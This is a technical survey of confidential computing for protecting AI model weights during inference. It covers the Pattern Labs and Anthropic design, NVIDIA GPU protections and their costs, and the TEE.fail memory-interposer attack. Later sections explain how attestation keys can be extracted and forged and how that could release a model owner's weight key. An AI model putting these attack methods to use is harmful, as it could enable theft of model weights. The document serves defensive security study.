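# Confidential computing and GPU trusted execution for protecting frontier model weights

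## The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design for confidential inference

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques that keep data secret while a processor is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and traffic on a network, but the data must be decrypted before a processor can compute with it. For a large language model, that data is the user's text and the model weights, which are the learned values that make up a trained model (up to a few trillion in the largest models). Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. During inference, when a trained model runs to answer a prompt, the weights and the prompt both sit decrypted in the memory of a machine that often belongs to someone else.

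Homomorphic encryption, a family of schemes for computing directly on encrypted numbers, would in principle remove the problem, but it is far too slow to use. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the fastest systems so far. Running Llama-3-8B, the system takes 94.5 seconds just to read in a prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments) on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and 25.3 seconds on eight. Llama-3-8B has 8 billion weights, a small fraction of a frontier model's size. The system also encrypts only the user's text and leaves the weights in plaintext on the server, so it would not protect them from theft.

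Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how special hardware could do this instead. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular. The paper distinguishes three parties. The model owner, usually the company that trained the model, wants to hide the weights and architecture from everyone else. The data owner is the user, who wants the same for prompts and answers. The service provider operates the machines. It has no secrets of its own in the computation but wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see theirs. One organisation can hold two of these roles. For example, a customer that runs a licensed model in its own data centre is both data owner and service provider, and the model owner then wants protection from its own customer.

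### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer. The operating system, the machine's operator and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) should not be able to read or write its memory. The processor encrypts that memory and disables breakpoints, traces and other debugging tools that an administrator could use to watch a program run. Software alone cannot provide this isolation, because an administrator can disable a protection in one part of the operating system's kernel by loading another part. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP turn a whole virtual machine into a TEE, called a confidential virtual machine.

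Isolation is of little use to a remote party who cannot tell a real TEE from an ordinary machine. So the hardware also computes a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the TEE, from the first boot code up to the application. This hash, called a measurement, is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the software changes. Attestation is a report of these measurements that the hardware signs with its own key. Someone who knows the expected measurements and trusts the manufacturer's signature can check the report before handing over a secret. A thief who obtained the signing key could forge a report for any software.

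### What the design consists of

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the secrecy of the weights (the "model aspect") and the secrecy of prompts and answers (the "data aspect") as separate goals. A system can achieve either one alone, because the secrets belong to different people and travel by different routes. Protecting only the weights lets a developer place its model in another company's cloud, or on a customer's premises, without exposing them. The data aspect amounts to an end-to-end encrypted channel between the data owner and the model. A data owner may also want to audit what happens to the text inside the TEE, since otherwise they have to trust the model owner.

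The design has three components. The first, the confidential inference service, runs the model. Its core is a program inside the TEE that can reach the outside world only through a tunnel to the host machine. Outside the TEE, the service provider runs a loader and some network proxies, which fetch the encrypted weights from storage and relay messages. The second component, the model provisioning procedure, encrypts the weights beforehand for storage in an ordinary cloud service. The third, the development and build environment, produces the program that goes into the TEE.

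Large models run on accelerators such as GPUs, which are separate from the main processor (CPU), so the protected area must cover both devices. Some accelerators have built-in isolation, encryption and attestation. The host can then forward the encrypted weights to the accelerator without being able to read them. Alternatively, a TEE on the CPU can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator, which requires two TEEs. If an accelerator lacks these features, the designer can bridge it to the CPU's TEE, either with hardware rules that let only the TEE reach the device or by making the entire virtual machine the TEE.

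Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that bridging is "not airtight", because data passes from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. Making the whole virtual machine the TEE also puts an operating system and its services inside the boundary, where attackers could exploit any flaw in them. The paper treats the accelerator as a single device and doesn't cover links between accelerators, though it notes that inference systems may split work across many accelerators.

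### How the key reaches the TEE

The weights arrive at the TEE encrypted, and the program inside needs a key to decrypt them. A key management service (KMS) holds that key and controls who may use it.

1. The host copies the encrypted weights into the TEE, where the program cannot yet read them.
2. The program generates a fresh pair of keys. The private key stays in the TEE's memory. The public key goes into the attestation next to the measurements, so that one hardware signature covers both.
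3. The TEE sends this attestation to the KMS over an encrypted connection, which the host's proxies relay.
4. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the programs that the model owner has approved.
5. If they match, the KMS encrypts the weight key to the public key from the attestation and sends it back.
6. The program recovers the weight key with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

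The TEE sends the KMS a signed message containing its measurement and a fresh public key, and the KMS returns the weight key encrypted to that public key. A hostile host can record both messages but can't decrypt the weight key, because it lacks the private key. If the host substitutes its own public key, the signature no longer verifies. If it loads a different program, the measurement changes and the KMS does not release the key. In the common variant called envelope encryption, the TEE sends the KMS the weight key in wrapped form, and the KMS unwraps it with a master key that never leaves the KMS.

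A user's prompt can reach the TEE in the same way. The user's software checks the attestation and encrypts the prompt to the public key inside it, so that only the attested program can read the prompt. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford prototype of this kind on an H100, with a new key exchange for each session. In a simpler design, the service provider decrypts the prompt on arrival, outside the TEE, and then passes it in. This still protects the weights, but it does not keep the user's data confidential from the provider.

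*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) implements both releases in one service. The secret weights are an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a public model. The adapter's owner and the user each verify the attestation separately before the owner releases the weight key and the user releases the prompt. In tests on real hardware, the checks detected modified applications and boot settings before either secret had left its owner. Such checks can be loosened in practice. The cloud platform reported its security status as out of date, which a strict policy would have rejected, but Li and colleagues set their experimental policy to accept it.

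Attestation also may not tell a user which machine they have connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which ties an attestation to TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections. The researchers found that an attacker could divert a connection from the legitimate server to a compromised machine without the client noticing. They tried seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design works differently, because the user encrypts the prompt itself to an attested key. Still, a user who accepts any machine with the right measurements learns what software it runs, but not where it is or who controls it.

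### Where to put the key service

These measures protect the weights only as well as the KMS protects the key. The most convenient place for the KMS is the model owner's account on the cloud that hosts the model, since some cloud key services can already check attestations. The rule that only a certain TEE may have the key is then a policy setting that administrators can edit.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example from Amazon's cloud. An attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up which key encrypts them. The attacker then makes a small edit to the key's policy to gain the right to decrypt, and uses the KMS to decrypt the weights without ever touching a TEE. The service provider, which the model owner wanted to exclude, could do much the same without taking over an account, because it runs the KMS and has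 physical access to it. The paper lists a cloud-native KMS among the risks to its own design.

If the model owner runs the KMS on a machine it controls, a cloud administrator no longer controls the policy. The owner then has to build a secure key service, protect its connection over an outside network and validate attestations correctly, none of which is easy. A mistake in the signature check would let a malicious program pass for the approved one.

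The KMS can also run inside the inference TEE, which generates the key and never releases it. The RAND research institute's two highest security levels for model weights, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this. However, some TEEs built on virtual machines have no persistent storage, so a restart would erase the key. A TEE that never shuts down can keep the key in its encrypted memory, but this creates other complications.

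Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise logging every use of the key, wherever the KMS is located. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline except when the service needs to load the weights, which would usually prevent an attacker with stolen credentials from logging in.

### Why the code has to be open to audit

An attestation identifies the program in the TEE but does not establish that the program is harmless. This program decrypts one party's weights and another party's prompts, and a few added lines could send either of them out through the tunnel. The paper therefore asks that the parties be able to read the source code. If the model owner and the service provider share it, each can check that the program protects its interests. If they publish it, users can check it too. Publishing the code reveals little because the program is a generic loader that works for many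 models. It must contain no secrets in any case, since anyone could extract them from the unencrypted program image.

However, the TEE runs the compiled program, not the source. If the model owner compiles it, the other parties must trust that it matches the source. A reproducible build removes the need for that trust because the same source always yields the same output, bit for bit. One party publishes the compiled program, and the others rebuild it from source and compare the results. If they match, the measurement in the attestation corresponds to the code the parties read. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the compiler's output, the container image around it and the final packaging for the TEE. If that isn't feasible, the parties can compare the program with its source using binary analysis tools, or adopt a program that a third party has built and vetted.

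Attackers can also target the tools and libraries used in the build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about build utilities for Intel's older SGX technology. The utilities were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have inserted malware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the loader needs. Vendors have begun to accept the demand for openness. The Canadian developer Cohere plans to open-source the full serving software behind its confidential product so that independent auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

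### What can still go wrong

The design assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the host, the network and the storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the remaining dangers into systemic risks, which come with the components the builder buys, and introduced risks, which the builder creates.

Systemic risks include flaws in the processor's memory isolation, physical attacks on the memory such as the TEE.fail attack of 2025, theft of the key that signs attestations, and tampering with the hardware before it reaches the data centre. The builder of an inference service can do little about any of these beyond installing patches quickly. For models at SL5, RAND recommends a team of experts to look for unknown flaws in the components.

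Introduced risks are more mundane. A KMS might release the key to a TEE running in debug mode, whose memory the host can inspect, or the access policy might be too generous. The most instructive example in the paper is "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is a TEE), in which an attacker reuses a retired program. Suppose the first version of the loader has a bug that lets a crafted input take it over. The model owner replaces it with a corrected version but leaves the old measurement on the KMS's approved list. An attacker who controls the host can then start the old version again. Its attestation is genuine and its measurement is still approved, so the KMS releases the key, and the attacker uses the known bug to read out the weights without breaking any cryptography.

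Encryption also protects stolen weights only until the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher, and an attacker can store the encrypted weights until then.

The design's largest limitation, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge, is that it covers only inference. Training normally takes place outside any TEE, so a plaintext copy of the weights exists before the design's protections begin. A thief who finds that copy, or a backup of it, can bypass the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic see two remedies. The owner can harden the training servers and destroy the plaintext once the encrypted version is ready, or train inside a TEE as well, so that the weights are secret from the start, even from the owner's own staff. They leave open how to build such a training system.

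### OpenPcc, a later implementation

By late 2026 several large companies had taken up confidential inference. *OTRO* (2026) lists Microsoft, Meta and Google as deploying it at production scale, and *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) notes that OpenAI said in November it was testing it. Anthropic bought Opaque Systems, a confidential computing company, in October (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). All these accounts focus on users' data, with almost no emphasis on weights.

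The same is true of *OpenPcc* (June 2026), an open-source prototype that implements much of the paper's outline on hardware anyone can buy. It runs Llama-3 8B in an Intel TDX virtual machine with one H100 attached. A gateway routes users' requests without being able to read them.

The design's main addition is a joint attestation. The machine collects evidence from both the CPU and the GPU and sends it to Intel's verification service, which returns a single signed token for both. The token also contains a hash of the machine's public key together with a one-time number from the verifier. The user's software checks that the signature is valid, that the reported state of the CPU and GPU meets its policy, and that hashing the public key it received gives the value in the token. If all three checks succeed, it encrypts the prompt. After each request, the machine erases the prompt and the model's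 intermediate state, which an attacker could use to reconstruct the text. Intel and NVIDIA vouch for the hardware, so the company that runs the service does not have to vouch for itself, whereas Apple does in its comparable Private Cloud Compute.

The protections slowed inference only slightly in testing. Compared with the same model behind the same kind of gateway with the protections off, the time to the first word of the answer rose by a median of 6.73%, and the speed of writing after that fell by a median of 3.78%, across 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The worst case was a 28.9% longer wait for a single very short prompt, where the GPU has so little to do that fixed delays dominate. An attestation takes about two seconds, but many requests can share one. With *N* requests per attestation, the delay is roughly 2032/*N* + 1.53 milliseconds per request,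 or about 22 milliseconds when *N* is 100. With 64 prompts of 1,024 tokens each, the first words arrived after 2.7 seconds. The same type of GPU needs a minute and a half for one short prompt under homomorphic encryption.

Some of the design has not been implemented. In a table comparing seven systems, *OpenPcc* gives its own system the top rating for reproducible builds and user anonymity. In its future work section, however, it acknowledges that the prototype lacks both a reproducible image and the relay that would hide users' IP addresses. The prototype's policy also accepts processors whose security status is out of date, the same compromise that Li and colleagues made.

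The more important gap for weight security is that the system has no procedure for releasing a model owner's key. Its threat model concerns prompts and answers, and the model it runs, Llama-3 8B, has public weights and fits on one GPU. The system's joint token ties one CPU report to one GPU report, and the project leaves to future work how to describe a model that runs across many attested GPUs.

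## How NVIDIA's GPUs protect weights in use, and what it costs

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, were the first commercial GPUs with built-in confidential computing. A setting called CC mode turns the protections on, but they also require a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. That virtual machine handles the weights before the GPU does and has full control over the GPU's settings, so an attacker who breaks into it also defeats the GPU's protections.

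NVIDIA has published little about the inner workings of CC mode, and most of the software is closed-source. Much of what outsiders know comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University. The researchers added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, swapped in modified libraries to observe the closed parts from outside, and checked their observations against NVIDIA's patents. Their server had eight H100s, but they could attach only one at a time to a confidential virtual machine.

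### How the weights get into an H100

When the GPU starts, a small security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it, so a hostile host can't load altered firmware. The firmware then starts the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU.

Next, the driver in the confidential virtual machine and the GPU System Processor set up an encrypted session and agree on a master secret. They derive 44 keys from it, each for a particular kind of traffic. Thirty-two of the keys are for the copy engines, which move large blocks of data in and out of the GPU.

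In CC mode, the GPU also uses a firewall to block the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from the protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. Normally an administrator can read and change the registers and memory over PCIe, the link between the CPU and the GPU. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte register space in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. With CC mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, and another 1,042 locations returned other values. NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether any of these locations are dangerous and asked NVIDIA to explain them.

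The GPU also supplies an attestation. Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique secret key fused into the chip. The GPU combines this secret with hashes of its firmware to derive another key, which it uses to sign the attestation. The attestation contains 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. Software in the virtual machine compares them with reference values from NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates involved. If this attestation and the CPU's are both valid, the key management service can release the weight key.

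The virtual machine can now decrypt the weights, but the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. The driver therefore encrypts the weights again with a session key, using AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects tampering. It places the result in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all read. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted weights over PCIe and decrypts them into the protected region. Both sides keep a counter that changes with every transfer, so if an attacker replays an old message, it fails the tampering check.

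Gu and colleagues had to infer part of this last step because CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, handles the transfer of weights, and the relevant parts are closed-source. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides some direct evidence. Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 GiB of data from a newer GPU, the B200, to the CPU and recorded every call to the decryption routine. The 17,505 calls covered 8.44 GiB, so essentially all the data crossed the link encrypted. Loading weights moves data in the opposite direction, but their timings show heavy encryption work on the CPU for bulk transfers in general.

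### Weaknesses that the IBM and Ohio State researchers found

Gu and colleagues identified six routes by which data passes between the virtual machine and the GPU. They checked each route for anything a hostile host could read or change, and reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team.

The most serious confirmed problems involve the commands that the driver sends to the GPU System Processor. The driver encrypts each command's contents but leaves the surrounding bookkeeping data in plaintext. This data includes a table of memory addresses whose first entry is the table's own address, so an attacker can find the table by scanning memory for a page that starts with its own address. The attacker can then track which commands are active and change the pointers that mark the next one to read. This could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, but the attacker can't read their contents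 or forge new ones.

Other leaks are smaller. In 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor, blocks of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than blocks of 8 to 256 bytes, so a host that times the traffic can guess at its size. The host can also see when a program makes a memory error, but not the error's details. The queue that sets up secure work on the GPU is exposed too, so an attacker could point it at different instructions. However, the GPU checks a signature on the instructions and would probably refuse to run them.

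The last of the confirmed weaknesses affects the erasure of GPU memory. The driver signs its erase commands, so an attacker can't alter them, but it doesn't encrypt them. The completion signal is unprotected because the security engine that erases memory can decrypt data but not encrypt it. An attacker could watch when memory is erased and tamper with the completion signal.

None of these flaws gave the researchers access to weights. They mostly reveal patterns of activity, and a few allow some interference. But the sixth route, CUDA itself, matters most to a model owner because it carries the weights, and outsiders still can't inspect it fully. Gu and colleagues could see which keys CUDA requested but not everything it did with them, so they marked its security as unknown.

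### What the H100 leaves unencrypted, and what Blackwell changes

The weights are unencrypted in the H100's memory. The firewall keeps the host's software out, but it can't stop someone who probes the memory chips directly. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks. The memory is inside the same package as the processor, under several protective layers. Gu and colleagues think that trying to reach it would be technically difficult and would probably destroy the chip.

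NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, is a more accessible target. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so its operator splits it over several, which constantly exchange intermediate results. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100 for single-GPU use only, unless the operator chooses the Protected PCIe setting, which places eight GPUs and the four switches between them under one confidential virtual machine. Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance. Someone who can tap the links or switches could read or alter that traffic. During inference, it is mainly data derived from users' prompts, since each GPU keeps its share of the weights in its own memory.

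Blackwell, the next generation, closes this gap. Its B200 and B300 encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

The literature is less clear on whether Blackwell also encrypts its memory. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what the hardware encrypts contains only PCIe transfers, the command channel and NVLink. They also did not audit any security property. NVIDIA's description of Blackwell covers the links and the attestation key but does not mention memory encryption. The weights in a B200 are therefore most likely in plaintext, as in an H100, and depend on the firewall and the packaging for protection.

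Both generations also still use the staging buffer. A planned feature called Trusted I/O would let an attested GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted link. This would remove the software encryption step and the risk that a programmer forgets to encrypt something. Linux gained initial support for it in February 2026, but the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested could not yet use it.

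### What the protections cost

Asad and Grunseid provide the most detailed measurements of Blackwell. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor with an interest in low overhead figures, but their method is careful. They ran each workload on the same machine with eight B200s, once with the protections on and once with them off, and kept the disks and model files identical.

| Workload | Cost of the protections |
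|---|---|
| Inference, one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Inference, one GPU, patched software | usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Inference, four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% |
| Inference, eight GPUs, long answers | 2.8–3.6% |
| Inference, eight GPUs, short answers | 14.4% |
| Training, eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training, eight GPUs, mixture-of-experts model | 11% |
| Training, eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

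The inference figures are reductions in throughput, and the training figures are increases in time per step. The multi-GPU inference tests used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, and prompts of 1,024 tokens. Long answers had 2,048 tokens and short ones 256. The 10 to 13% range for training in the paper's summary leaves out the 8-bit result.

Individual runs were noisy. Two single runs of the same eight-GPU setup with long answers showed overheads of 1.1% and 4.8%, so Asad and Grunseid repeated that test five times in each mode, over two sessions, and got an overhead of about 3%.

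#### Why the same hardware can lose 1% or 39%

The GPU's arithmetic barely slows down. The delays come from communication, and the largest avoidable ones come from how the CPU sends work to the GPU.

To produce the next token, a model runs a long series of small GPU programs called kernels. The CPU launches each one with a command, which in CC mode travels over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that a launch took 3.45 microseconds (µs) with CC mode off and 15.7 µs with it on.

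They then built a stripped-down imitation of a language model that needs 181 kernel launches per step. When the CPU launched every kernel separately, CC mode raised the time per step from 2,644 to 6,358 µs. NVIDIA's software can record the whole series in advance as a "CUDA graph", which the CPU launches with one command. With a CUDA graph, CC mode raised the time per step only from 2,500 to 2,589 µs. The GPU did the same work in both cases, so nearly all of the slowdown came from launching the kernels separately.

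Their rule of thumb is that each launch adds 12 µs to a step. For the imitation model, this predicts about 2,170 µs of extra time per step, but the actual figure was 3,714 µs, or about 20 µs per launch. The researchers call 12 µs a floor, and they measured about 31 µs per launch with all eight GPUs in use. The rule fits better for a real model running on vLLM, a popular inference program that splits its graph into pieces and so needs about 185 launches per step. The predicted delay was 2,220 µs, and the measured delay was 2,280 µs.

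The losses of 34 to 39% have a related cause. After each step, the GPU sends the new tokens back to the CPU. Inference software normally hides this transfer by starting the next step at the same time. In CC mode, the copy has to go through the encrypted staging buffer and the software waits for it, leaving the GPU idle. At 64 simultaneous requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker removed almost all of the loss. An operator who turns on CC mode with unmodified software may therefore greatly overestimate how much confidential computing has to slow inference.

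CC mode also makes software harder to tune. It disables fine-grained timers and profiling tools because they could leak information about the protected computation. Some inference programs use those timers to pick the fastest version of each kernel and can pick a slow one without them.

#### Encrypted traffic between GPUs

Software changes can't remove the slowdown from NVLink encryption. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced bandwidth for direct transfers between GPUs by 11 to 18% and raised the delay for a very small transfer from 3.7 to 14.5 µs. They report a bandwidth loss of about 10% for the operation in which all GPUs combine their results, but their figures of 185 and 156 gigabytes per second (GB/s) imply 16%.

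The effect on users depends on what share of their time the GPUs spend exchanging data. They exchange a lot while the model reads a prompt and very little while it writes, one token at a time. Long answers spread the overhead of reading over more tokens, which explains the gap between 14.4% and 3% in the table. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the overhead and kept 94% of the throughput.

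Training exchanges a lot of data at every step, so its overhead is higher. The largest gap in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design is that it protects weights only after training. These results suggest that the overhead of training inside a TEE is acceptable on one machine. Frontier training runs use many machines, however, and CC mode on this system blocks the usual technique for moving data directly between GPUs over a network, so the data has to pass through the CPUs and the encrypted staging buffers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much overhead this adds.

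#### Loading the weights

Encryption slows loading a model much more than running it. Each GPU's encrypted connection uses only one CPU core at a time, which limits it to about 10 GB/s, but several GPUs can load in parallel. At that rate, a model with 1 TB of weights split evenly over eight B200s would load in about 12.5 seconds, with each GPU loading 125 GB.

This is a best case. In another test, Asad and Grunseid measured only 3.5 GB/s, against 51.6 GB/s without the protections. At those speeds, loading would take about 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The extra half minute matters little for a service that loads its model once and runs for days, but the slower transfers would matter for a system that keeps part of the model in CPU memory and fetches it during use. The researchers advise against doing that in CC mode.

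#### Other measurements

NVIDIA tested a model with 397 billion weights on the B300 and found throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5% across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of requests, with a median of 3.5%. The company advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which two of the 14 combinations reached. The OpenPcc prototype's slowdown on a single H100 was similar. A slowdown of a few percent seems realistic for well-configured inference, though the largest model tested is much smaller than the largest frontier models.

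### Products for model developers

On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing aimed at frontier developers. A bare-metal server is one that a customer rents whole, without the cloud provider's virtualisation software. The product lets developers run sensitive models on these servers in other companies' data centres while managing their own software, according to *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻. NVIDIA already offered confidential computing for virtual machines and for containers, which are packaged applications. In the same announcement, it extended support to Grace Blackwell NVL72, a system that links 72 GPUs in one rack. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and several other cloud companies support NVIDIA's confidential computing.

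According to NVIDIA, the model owner operates and verifies the machine in Confidential Bare Metal, and the infrastructure provider is outside the trust boundary. In the terms of the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper, this protects the model owner from the service provider. The owner's administrators remain inside the boundary. CC mode on the H100 requires a confidential virtual machine, and NVIDIA doesn't explain on its product page what protects the CPU's memory on a server without one. The provider also still physically possesses the hardware.

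Some companies already use the technology to place weights on their customers' premises. NVIDIA names the speech company Deepgram, along with Dell and SpaceXAI, which protect proprietary weights on Blackwell GPUs this way.

Cohere draws the boundary differently in Model Vault, an inference service that gives each customer a separate installation. Kerner reports that, with the September 2026 encrypted version, Cohere promises that neither it nor the cloud provider can see a customer's data. The promise does not cover Cohere's weights. Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to the service.

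## The TEE.fail attack and what it showed

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA design their protections assuming that nobody tampers with the machine itself. On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that breaks this assumption. They targeted DDR5, the current generation of server memory, using an interposer, a device that sits between a processor and its memory and records the traffic between them.

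In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report that hobbyists could build the attack equipment from secondhand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors, and extracted attestation keys for SGX and TDX from fully updated Intel machines with the trusted status "UpToDate".

Goodin (2025) points out in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that the attacker also has to control the server's operating system. The server's operator can do this easily, and a TEE is meant to protect its secrets even when the attacker has that control. One version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase, and the attacker can remove it after the attack.

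Two attacks on the older DDR4 memory had appeared a few weeks earlier. WireTap, by some of the same researchers, also recorded memory traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven, used a module costing less than 50 euros to interfere with memory instead of only recording traffic. The module makes several addresses lead to the same physical location, which lets the attacker access encrypted data through the wrong address. According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), both attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon platforms. The TEE.fail attack extended the problem to current platforms.

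### Why encrypted memory still leaks

Server processors encrypt memory with AES and mix the physical address into the calculation, so the same value encrypts differently at different addresses. But the encryption uses no randomness, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext, as long as the key hasn't changed. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

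An observer can't decrypt such memory directly but can recognise when a value repeats. An observer who also knows or chooses some of the values a program writes can build a dictionary that translates ciphertexts back into values. According to Keysight (2025), the WireTap attackers built one by writing known data and recording the resulting ciphertexts, then used it to decode a secret key.

AMD's encryption works the same way (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). Zen 5 processors add ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory but does not stop a device attached to the memory itself.

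A dictionary only works when the set of possible values is small, so it is probably a poor tool for reading model weights directly. The processor encrypts memory in 128-bit blocks, and a block holding eight 16-bit weights has far too many possible values to list. Cryptographic keys are an easier target because of how programs use them.

### From repeated values to a signing key

Intel's attestation uses ECDSA, a common algorithm for digital signatures. To sign a message, the signer picks a fresh secret number *k*, derives a public number *r* from it and computes

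s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

Here *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a fixed public number. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who has the signed message therefore knows everything in the equation except *k* and *d*. If they learn *k*, they can multiply both sides by it, subtract *h* and divide by *r*:

d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n

One signature is enough to recover the private key.

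The secret number *k* leaks while the program computes *r*, which involves multiplying a point on an elliptic curve by *k*. To save time, the program cuts *k* into short pieces, prepares a table with one entry for every value a piece can take, and then uses the entry that matches each piece in turn. With four-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit number would have 64 pieces to match. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table's entries and learned *k* piece by piece by observing which ciphertext appeared. They recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

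On the AMD machine, the researchers extracted signing keys from the ECDSA code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine with ciphertext hiding on. The code was "constant-time", a precaution cryptographers already take so that timing doesn't depend on the key. This didn't help, because the interposer let the researchers recognise the values themselves.

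The Intel result is more serious than the AMD one, where the stolen keys belonged to software in the virtual machine, not to the chip's own attestation. On Intel, the stolen key is one that Intel certifies as belonging to a genuine chip, and it is used to certify the keys that sign attestations. Anyone who holds it can create their own attestation key and use any computer to sign whatever report they like. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says that the researchers forged a TDX report that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical.

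### Borrowed GPU reports

TEE.fail exploits the way GPU attestation depends on CPU attestation, without reading the GPU's memory or stealing NVIDIA's keys. An NVIDIA GPU's signed report doesn't identify the virtual machine that the GPU serves. Normally, software inside an attested virtual machine checks the GPU's report, so trust in the connection between them rests on the CPU's attestation. If an attacker can forge that attestation, there is no longer any proof that the GPU's report belongs to the machine doing the work.

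Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, a tool for running applications in TDX virtual machines. They presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, so an attacker doesn't need to own a confidential GPU. The application passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. They repeated this with two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one that served as a front end for a language model.

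A joint token covering both the CPU and the GPU, like the one in OpenPcc, would probably not prevent this attack, because Intel's verification service would receive a forged CPU report and a borrowed GPU report that would each look valid.

### What a forged attestation would do to model weights

The researchers did not steal any model weights, but they obtained a comparable secret from Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its users' data confidential. All its validators share one master key, which a new machine receives after passing attestation. The WireTap team received the key by joining the network's test version with a forged attestation. With TEE.fail, the researchers extracted a private key from a running enclave and used it to obtain the master key without forging anything.

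The same approach should work against the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, although this is an inference from how the design releases keys. The KMS checks only the hardware signature and the measurement, so an attacker with a stolen Intel key could sign a report containing an approved measurement and their own public key. The KMS would then encrypt the weight key so that the attacker could decrypt it. The attacker would also need the encrypted weights, which the design assumes an attacker can copy from storage.

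If the KMS accepts any genuine Intel chip, the stolen key can come from a server that the attacker bought and took apart at home, so guards at the data centre where the model runs would not prevent this.

An attacker with physical access to the real inference server could also let the genuine attestation proceed and then extract the private key the program uses to decrypt the weight key. This would resemble the attack on Secret Network's enclave, and the OpenSSL result suggests that AMD machines are vulnerable to it too. A KMS could not detect this attack by checking signatures more carefully.

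### Where the vendors' reply holds

All three companies exclude physical attacks of this kind from what they promise. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its position. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with controls such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs, but TDX is one of the technologies the researchers broke.

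Some of the industry's public claims were broader than this. Goodin found that NVIDIA said its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that Anthropic wrote in a post that the enclave "includes protections against physical attacks".

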